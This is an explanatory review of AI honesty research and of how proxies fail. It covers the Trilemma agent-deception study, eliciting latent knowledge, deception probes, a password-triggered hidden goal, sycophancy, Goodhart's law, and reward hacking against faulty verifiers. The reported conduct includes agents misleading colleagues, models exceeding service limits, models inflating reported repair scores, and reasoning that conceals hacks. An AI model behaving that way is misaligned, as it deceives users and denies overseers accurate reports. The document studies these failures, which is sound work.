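*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies what agents do when nobody tells them to lie but honesty conflicts with other demands on them. It simulates a company where AI agents divide up tasks on behalf of employees. Alice and Carol, both data scientists, must take different tasks, one of which means working with Bob. Private messages show that both avoid Bob because of repeated harassment. Their agents can read these messages, but their instructions forbid them to reveal anything their employee shared privately. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

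An agent that wants to keep Alice away from Bob can mislead the others, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give up and take the task. Refusing to explain is honest and keeps the secret, but it leaves the work unassigned unless the other agent gives in.

The researchers ran 140 such agents on seven open-weight models, whose written reasoning they could read. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

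| What the agent did | Agents |
|---|---|
| Made a false claim after acknowledging in its reasoning that it was false | 20 |
| Made a false claim after reading the contrary evidence, without acknowledging it | 21 |
| Presented something true as its reason, in place of the real one | 66 |
| Didn't deceive anyone | 28 |

Forty-one agents also revealed the secret that Bob was the problem. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

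A test that looked only for false claims would have missed 66 of the 107 agents that deceived others. Taraz and colleagues could recognise the false claims because they had planted the facts, such as a message in which Alice admits to being unprepared for the task without Bob. They relied on the agent's reasoning to label a true statement as misleading. That evidence isn't available when developers hide a model's reasoning, and it is less reliable when the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

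A second experiment detected misleading truths with less reliance on reading the agents' reasoning. George, a colleague, asks Alice for help at 4 pm, the only time Bob can hold the first meeting. Alice's agent, which has a reason to avoid Bob, can accept George's request and then truthfully say that Alice is busy. GPT-5.6 Sol presented this commitment as fixed in eight of ten runs. When the researchers removed the reason to avoid Bob, agents usually asked George to reschedule, which shows that the commitment wasn't the real reason for turning Bob down.

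Results for one kind of deception poorly predicted results for the other. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 deceived others every time. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol often used the excuse, and Kimi K3 rarely did. Stricter secrecy instructions in the second experiment may explain part of the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Without such instructions, 71% of agents revealed the secret. A general instruction reduced this to 29% and a strong one to 1%, but the share of agents that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% to about 20%. In a separate test, telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't reduce false claims, which stayed at about 30 per 100 agents.

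The agents' written reasoning suggests why that instruction failed. Of the 20 agents that acknowledged a claim was false, 18 then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. This closely resembles the strategic delusion Evans and colleagues described, although it happened within a single conversation rather than through training. Most of these agents would have passed an honesty check that compared their statements with their final conclusions. Taraz and colleagues used only one scenario and don't claim that agents deceive people this often elsewhere.

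### What the reporter learns

Researchers can plant the facts only in a situation they have built themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how people could get the truth from an AI that knows something they cannot check.

Their example is a vault that an AI runs to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. If the AI predicts that video correctly, it presumably has information about the tampering, because the tampering produces the picture.

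People could try to extract this information by adding a reporter that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They could train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder cases. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" uses the AI's internal state to report whether the diamond is there. A "human simulator" reports what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe.

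| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can reliably label only cases like the first two, and both reporters answer all of those correctly. They therefore have the same training loss, so the data can't favour the truthful one. Labelling errors may even favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 5 cases in 10,000, the human simulator matches all five wrong labels, while training penalises the direct translator for answering those cases correctly.

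The earlier measurements don't distinguish the two reporters either. On questions with known answers, the human simulator is as accurate and as well calibrated as the direct translator. It is consistent as long as the person it simulates is. It would also pass MASK, since it gives the same answer with and without pressure.

Training would not necessarily produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think the direct translator is also plausible, because the AI already has to understand the situation to predict the video, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works even in the worst case. They consider various ways to enrich the training data and favour honest reporters, and argue that none is sufficient. They also support adding more cameras, but think it is dangerous to depend on them if the AI may be searching for plans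 that fool every camera.

People can create some examples of the third kind. Engineers could secretly replace the diamond with a glass copy and see whether the reporter detects the swap when the usual evaluators don't. A reporter that simulates the evaluators would fail this test, but one that simulates the engineers would pass and still give the wrong answer when a trick fooled the engineers too.

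### Probes and confessions

A probe is a more direct way to look for what an AI knows. Researchers record a model's internal state $h$ while it makes statements that they have labelled as honest or deceptive, then find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$w \cdot h + b$$

is high for the deceptive ones and low for the others. They can then score new statements almost for free.

The safety nonprofit FAR.AI argues for this approach in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). One of its demonstrations is a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. The model denied having a hidden goal under repeated questioning and threats, but admitted it when someone entered a password. The questioners had no reason to doubt the model based on its answers, but they might have found one by examining its internal state.

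The argument depends on the assumption that a model needs an internal record of the truth to keep up a careful deception. This is plausible for a model that lies only when it predicts it won't be caught, but less so for one that has learned to answer "no" automatically when someone asks whether it is misaligned. The record also has to be in a form that a simple probe can read, and the probe has to work on statements unlike those in its training data. FAR.AI says that simple probes have performed well so far, but calls their generalization to unfamiliar statements under-explored.

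Some information seems easier to find in the internal state than in words. A probe could partly detect when a hint had changed a model's answer, although text translations of the same internal states never mentioned the hint. But the labels in that experiment came from runs without the hint. For the vault, people would have to label the training examples themselves, so a probe could learn to detect what a person would believe, just as the reporter could.

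Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. If a model makes 100,000 statements and 100 are lies, the probe flags 95 lies and 999 honest statements, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. That is accurate enough for choosing which statements to examine more closely, but not for concluding that a particular statement is a lie.

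FAR.AI also suggests a way to look for misleading omissions. After an answer, testers could ask the model whether it had answered everything as a fully informed user would expect. They would then insert "yes" as the model's reply and check whether the probe flagged it as a lie. Nobody knows yet whether probes work on statements that the model didn't choose to make. Evans and colleagues proposed a similar follow-up question, but theirs helps only if the AI answers it truthfully.

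Developers can also try to train models to answer such questions truthfully. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a version of GPT-5 to add a confession after its main answer, explaining how well it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the main answer. When the model had lied or hidden a shortcoming, it often confessed, and the training made it modestly more likely to do so.

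The method assumes that confessing is easier than inventing a cover story that satisfies whoever grades the confession. This is likely when the grader can see the fault, for example in a log of what the model did. If the grader can't see it, a false report of good behaviour earns the same reward as a true one, as in the vault problem. A model also can't confess to something it doesn't recognise. The 12 agents that convinced themselves of a false claim might well have sincerely reported that they had been honest.

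### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build an AI that has no reason to deceive anyone, and argues that it can be safe even if some of its answers are wrong. The AI only estimates the probability that a statement is true. Ideally it would give the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and all its data. The paper calls such a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated, fair and not chosen for their effects.

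In this design, if a guard's report contains the sentence "the diamond is safe", the training data records only that the guard wrote it. Direct measurements and proven results count as facts, but the predictor assigns a probability to the diamond really being safe. That probability can be very different from the probability that a person would say the diamond is safe. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people say without imitating it.

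The training also has to ignore the effects of the predictor's answers. Suppose developers published an AI's forecasts about banks and rewarded it for each one that came true. It could learn to predict that a healthy bank would fail, because the forecast might scare customers into withdrawing their money and so cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training on fixed data, so nothing that happens after an answer can affect the training.

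Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release an answer. It asks the predictor how likely harm is with the answer ($p$) and without it ($p_0$), and withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, for example, an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 5% would score 1.65, and the guardrail would withhold it. An answer that raised the chance from 1% to 1.5% would score 0.41, and the guardrail would allow it.

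The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even with this guardrail. The argument is that serious harm would usually require the predictor to understate the danger in many answers at once. Such predictors are assumed to be rare among those that training could produce, and nothing in the training steers towards them. For example, if a disaster required 20 understatements, and each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20.

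This requires less than a full solution to the vault problem, because the predictor doesn't have to determine whether the camera is showing a fake. If it predicts a 40% chance that a plan will lose the diamond, a suitable guardrail will block the plan.

But errors can all go in the same direction without anyone intending it. A human simulator would understate the danger every time the video looked good, and always for the same reason. Separating claims from facts in the data is supposed to prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues give only the requirements for that step, not a finished algorithm. They also acknowledge that the wording of a factual statement doesn't fix its meaning, which has to come from the wider pattern of evidence. So the predictor could still learn to treat "the diamond is safe" as meaning "the diamond looks safe." The theorem is a stronger argument that the predictor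 won't scheme than that its answers will mean what people think they mean.

The theorem also measures danger by what someone could predict from the data. If the data contains no sign that a drug damages the liver, the ideal predictor will miss the danger, and the guardrail will let a recommendation for the drug through. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from the guarantee. People could also build the predictor into an agent that pursues goals, and the theorem doesn't show that such an agent would be honest.

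## How much of long-term benefit can be checked early

Even an honest advisor may not know whether its advice will help in the long run, and people usually have to decide before anyone can find out. Parents who move abroad for their children's schooling may need twenty years to learn how it turned out. Until then, they can only watch early signs, such as the children's marks, and hope that these predict the long-term outcomes they want.

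People can disagree about what counts as a benefit, and they can change their minds. A parent who cares most about the children's careers when the family moves may feel differently in twenty years, partly because of the move. Waiting long enough to see the results doesn't settle these disagreements.

### What an early measure has to do

Medicine has the longest record of dealing with the delay. Doctors use early measures, called surrogates, in place of late outcomes. In a cancer trial, for example, tumour size can be a surrogate for survival.

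In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let $W$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the late outcome. Prentice's main condition is

$$\Pr(Y \mid S, W) = \Pr(Y \mid S)$$

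Once someone knows the surrogate, knowing whether the patient had the treatment doesn't help them predict the outcome any better. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect both.

The main condition requires much more than a correlation. Suppose heart patients with many irregular beats have a 10% chance of dying within a year, and those with few have a 4% chance. If a drug gets rid of the irregular beats and the condition holds, a patient's risk falls from 10% to 4%. But if the drug also adds eight percentage points of risk in some other way, the risk rises to 12%. The condition then fails, even though irregular beats still predict death among patients who don't take the drug.

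*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic, because the surrogate must account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a measure can also meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. A surrogate that worked for earlier drugs may therefore fail to predict the effect of a new one.

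### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed patients

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known case of a plausible surrogate failing. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats would prevent some of the deaths. The trial compared encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress the beats, with a placebo.

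After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The trial had admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the early measure looked good for all of them. Other warning signs wouldn't have helped much, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups. A doctor treating one patient at a time would have seen the extra beats disappear, and could easily have blamed a later death on the heart disease. Detecting the harm required a randomised comparison that counted deaths.

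Evidence against a surrogate can be as hard to generalise as evidence for one. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the trial's result to people with heart conditions it hadn't studied.

### What better cancer detection says about lives saved

A Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography had much better results, but its measures also do not include the outcome that matters most. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and marked suspicious areas for them.

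Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). This difference wasn't statistically significant, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure. A new trial would need roughly eleven times as many women to have a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

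The rise in detection is the firmer result statistically, but it is weaker evidence of lives saved. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round of screening would probably have caught some of the other extra cancers, and finding them sooner may or may not have helped. Some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Even with no fall in interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised the detection rate to about 78%.

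Interval cancers are a better guide, because they are typically more aggressive and screening has failed to catch them in time. The AI group also had fewer large or invasive ones, though the researchers present these differences only as descriptive. None of these measures counts deaths. Mammography is the only screening test shown to reduce deaths from breast cancer, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, so better screening would plausibly prevent more of them. But nobody has measured how many lives the AI saves, and two years of follow-up is probably too short to do so. The cancer figures also wouldn't reveal a slow decline in radiologists' skill, a kind of harm that *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers.

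### Combining several early measures

If one early measure misses part of a treatment's effect, several together may miss less. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them in three steps:

1. In older records that include the late outcome, work out how well the early measures predict it.
2. In a new trial that has only early measures so far, use that relationship to predict each person's late outcome.
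3. Compare the average prediction for people who had the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

The prediction is the surrogate index:

$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

Here $s$ stands for a person's early measures and $x$ for facts about the person from before the treatment, such as age. Suppose older school records show that the graduation rate is 2 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 1, the predicted rise in the graduation rate is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 percentage points.

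The method assumes that the early measures together meet Prentice's condition, and that they predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and the new trial. Athey and colleagues use online adverts to illustrate how these assumptions can fail. If clicks on informative adverts were associated with sales in the past, a misleading advert that attracts many clicks will look like a success even if nobody buys anything. Adding time spent on the website as a measure would probably reduce the error, but might not remove it.

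Neither assumption can be tested while the late outcome is missing. If Prentice's condition fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the early data can't rule out any long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. The researchers set the late results aside and tried to predict them, using records from three other places to build the index:

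| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Predicted nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the true long-term effect, while assuming that the early effect would last would have led to an overestimate of more than five points. But with three quarters or fewer, the early measures clearly missed part of the programme's effect. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of data to check against. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed such tests, for future programmes of the same kind to use.

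The index also predicts only the outcome someone chose. The people in this trial were on welfare for families with dependent children. A parent who would rather have stayed home with a young child might not count a job as a benefit, however accurately the index predicted it.

### Approval now and regret later

With AI advice, the usual early measure is whether the user likes the answer. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this went wrong with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. In a small trial, people seemed to like the new version, and automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users' response.

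OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. None of the tests required for release had measured flattery. OpenAI's account includes no follow-up of users, so it shows that the approval process missed the fault but not how much lasting harm the fault did.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. People rated the flattering answers higher, trusted the AI that gave them more and were more willing to use it again. But the flattery weakened their intentions to behave well towards others. These are early measures, and an intention on the day of the experiment may not predict how the conflict turns out.

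Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared approval with a result that people learned about soon afterwards. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot using feedback from a simulated customer. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the chat, and the other from ratings given after the customer had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people used one version or the other to shop for items that had to meet certain requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution:

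| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (from buyers' choices to keep or return the item) | 64% | 23% |

Judged by immediate ratings alone, the two chatbots looked about equally good. These ratings correlated with how well the purchase suited the buyer for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other. The ratings were therefore informative about one chatbot and close to useless for the other, much as a surrogate can work for one drug and fail for another.

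Hindsight feedback works well here because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues found that it can help even when the outcomes are simulated. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But a simulation of how someone will feel about a career change in ten years is a forecast that nobody can check any sooner than the advice itself.

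### People who never come to regret it

Regret is also a poor measure when people don't realise anything went wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

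Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers consider both counts lower bounds, because many people who regret taking advice never come back to say so.

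They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values, but above average when people had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. In such cases approval is misleading, and waiting for users to express regret might not help.

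The evidence has several weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues saw single conversations rather than people's lives, and users choose which conversations to rate. Claude graded the conversations, and although its grades were within one level of a human grader's more than 95% of the time, that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The higher ratings might also partly reflect a wish to let someone else decide, which isn't always harmful.

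The definition of disempowerment also depends on a particular view of benefit. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that replaces a user's judgement with its own may harm them even if the aim is to help. Someone who values obedience to a religious teacher might disagree. The definition allows for people who choose to defer, but a single conversation rarely shows whether they are following their own values or have adopted the AI's.

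Trials that follow the same people avoid some of these problems, though so far they have been short. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot. After a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among people who used it and by 7.3 points in the control group. This advantage was smaller than after a week, which suggests that the one-week result correctly indicated the direction of the effect but overstated the lasting benefit.

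*Tailored to you* (2026) found that, by the fifth session, personalising a chatbot had made no difference to people's self-efficacy, their general sense of being able to manage things. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison group also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how chatbots in general affect self-efficacy. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a wellbeing app for students, and *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot that asked about people's mood every week. None of these trials lasted long enough to show how years of AI advice affect someone.

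### Goals with and without a tested measure

Researchers have compared early measures with later outcomes for some of these goals but not for others:

| Long-term goal | Early measure | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving after a heart attack | Fewer extra heartbeats | Wrong direction for two drugs |
| Staying in work for nine years | Six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records | Close in one programme |
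| Getting over a breakup | Distress after a week | Right direction after a month, but too optimistic |
| Avoiding death from breast cancer through AI-supported screening | Interval cancers | No comparison yet |
| Keeping one's own judgement after years of AI advice | No established measure | None |
| Keeping human influence over the economy and culture | No established measure | None |

Collecting records for longer may not be enough to show the long-term effects of AI advice. A surrogate index needs older records in which the early measures predict the outcome the same way they do now. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a nine-year study of its users would describe a model that had long since changed. The records could still be useful if what matters is how people respond to advice in general, but that assumption would need testing with each new kind of AI.

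AI's influence on a whole society is even harder to study. Sharma and colleagues discuss the possibility that people will gradually lose control of the economy and culture as AI takes over more of the work. Researchers can compare towns or companies that adopt AI at different times, but they can't compare this world with one that has no AI.

To check whether using an AI changes what people value, researchers could ask people what they would count as a good result before they start using one, then ask again years later and compare their answers with those of similar people who hadn't used one. If the users had moved towards the values the AI tends to express and the others hadn't, the users' later approval would be weak evidence that the advice had been good. Some users might still have changed their minds for good reasons, and the comparison couldn't show which ones.

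## Whether a proxy holds up when an AI is trained on it

A proxy that tracks its goal may stop doing so once developers train an AI to score well on it. The grid avoids this problem if the AI can't alter the display, because the only way to bring the number to 0 is to bring the person to the target. Most proxies only tend to rise as the goal gets closer, so training on them can also reward behaviour that raises the score but does nothing for the goal.

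This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms.

In the regressional form, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player.

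In the extremal form, selection pushes the proxy into a range where it no longer tracks what it is meant to measure. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Its highest readings are then a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

In the causal form, people act on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by changing them in the register, without the students learning any more. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats while more patients died are a similar case.

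In the adversarial form, someone with other aims exploits the proxy. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### How much of a high score is error

The regressional form is the simplest to calculate. Suppose that each answer an AI might give has a true value $X$, and that its proxy score $M$ is this value plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed around 0. If the value has variance 1 and the error has variance $\sigma^2$, an answer with a score of $m$ has an expected value of

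$$E[X \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

An unusually high score comes partly from value and partly from error, in proportion to their variances. If value and error both have variance 1, half of the score is value, so a score of 4 predicts a value of 2. If the error instead has variance 9, only a tenth of the score is value, and the same score predicts a value of 0.4.

A person could still get a value of 2 with the noisier proxy by searching until an answer scores at least 20, but the search would take much longer. About one answer in 8 billion scores that high on the noisier proxy, while about one in 430 scores at least 4 on the better one.

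The noisy proxy overstates the value, but a higher score still always predicts a higher value. Someone who knows the two variances can also correct for the overstatement, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form to deal with.

### Errors with heavy tails

That result depends on the errors being normally distributed, so that very large ones almost never happen. In distributions with heavy tails, extreme errors are rare but still common enough to matter. For example, a bug in a scoring program might give a million points to a blank page.

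Suppose the values are still normal, but the chance that an error exceeds $z$ is $1/z^2$ (for any $z$ of at least 1). Errors above 10 then occur once in 100 answers, and errors above 30 once in 900. The expected value of an answer now depends on its score in a very different way:

| Proxy score | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 9 | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
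| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 3 | 0.1 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an answer that scores 30 is nearly always an ordinary answer with a huge error, because the true value of an answer almost never exceeds 4. The harder someone selects for the score, the closer they get to picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

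Developers often try to prevent such problems by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the old and new models are to give each answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this works when errors in the reward have light tails, because relaxing the penalty then lets the best model reach any level of true value. When the errors have heavy tails, some models can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

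This is possible because a model can greatly raise its average score while barely changing its behavior. If one rare answer scores a million, a model that gives it in one conversation out of 1,000 raises its average by about 1,000 without changing the other 999. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy ones, which are common in the real world.

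### Training on predicted approval

Human judgements are expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then train the AI to score well on those predictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this second stage of training goes too far. The study used GPT-3 models, which are far weaker than today's, but it is still a useful measurement of Goodhart's law because the researchers could see the "true" score throughout.

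They managed this by letting a large reward model stand in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models trained on these labels served as proxies. As the researchers optimised an AI against a proxy, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they generated $n$ answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gain in the true score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

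where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. That is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because $d$ grows slowly with the number of answers, from 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, with the same rise and fall.

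If normally distributed noise had been the only problem, the true score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra words have stopped helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. Larger AIs gained less from the training, but they didn't over-optimise any more than smaller ones.

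The study probably understates the problem for today's systems. Its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and it treated a reward model as the truth, which leaves out people's own mistakes in judgement. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an agent rewarded for approval learns what its supervisor accepts rather than how to do the task. If agents supervise other agents, each layer works from an imperfect model of what the layer above will approve, and the errors can accumulate unnoticed. Lumbroso doesn't test this experimentally, but the argument fits OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update, which people liked partly because it flattered them.

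### Rewards that a program can verify

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, so there is no reward model to exploit, but the program can still accept wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) summarises conflicting results on how much this matters. In one study, adding noise of up to 20% to the verdicts left performance within one point of normal training. Another suggested that the wrong programs a model writes after training are ones it already wrote before training. Other studies found that training amplified exploits learned from a small amount of contaminated data, or that systematic errors in the checker made training stall or collapse.

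Much of the conflict may come from the difference between random and systematic errors. Suppose a program accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. If its mistakes are random, right answers are far more likely to earn the reward, so the model still learns to give them. But suppose the accepted 1% are all answers of one kind, which the program accepts every time. Those answers earn the reward more reliably than right ones, so the model scores best by always giving them. Someone who measured only the program's error rate before training couldn't tell the two cases apart.

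*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the harm from training a model on a faulty checker. The researchers built an exact checker and seven versions of it, each with a fault at one stage. They trained a small model on the faulty versions and scored every output with the exact checker. Training on one over-generous version gave the model a lower true reward than training on the exact checker in every repeat of the experiment, and significantly lower in most. The model exploited another over-generous version even more.

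Exploits can be mundane. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has to work out a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often list the label of each example instead of finding the rule.

A checker can also confirm that the AI did the task but miss what else it did. A test might check only whether an agent booked a meeting, and pass it even if it deleted a colleague's appointment to make room. This error is systematic because the test misses the deletion every time. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looked for such omissions in two sets of tests for AI agents. The paper cites a study in which making half of the training checkers too permissive reduced a model's true capability by seven points. Adding an AI judge may not help much. In another study the paper cites, the best judge for this kind of mistake, GPT-5.5,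 correctly identified it in only 24.1% of 232 runs with harmful side effects.

Even a reward that measures the work perfectly can encourage bad behaviour. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small Qwen model on tasks that it could complete within the rules but that earned more reward if it broke them. One task limited the model's calls to an outside service. Training made the model do more real work, partly by exceeding that limit. In a software-repair task, where the reward depended on reports of the repair, the reported score neared its maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

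In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, yet after 128 training updates the model broke the rules profitably in 97.9% of attempts at the service task. Some violations also appeared on tasks where the original model had shown none. That doesn't prove that training created them, because a violation that happens 3% of the time could easily fail to appear in 36 attempts, the number in one of Shen's comparisons. But someone relying on the model has much the same problem whether training created the behaviour or made a rare one common.

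Exploiting rewards, known as reward hacking, may also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking led to broader misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce this with open models, found consistent reward hacking but serious misalignment only on some tests.

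### A penalty on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is most useful as a check if developers don't train the model to make that reasoning look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google trained a model this way by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

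Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| How often solutions had features associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

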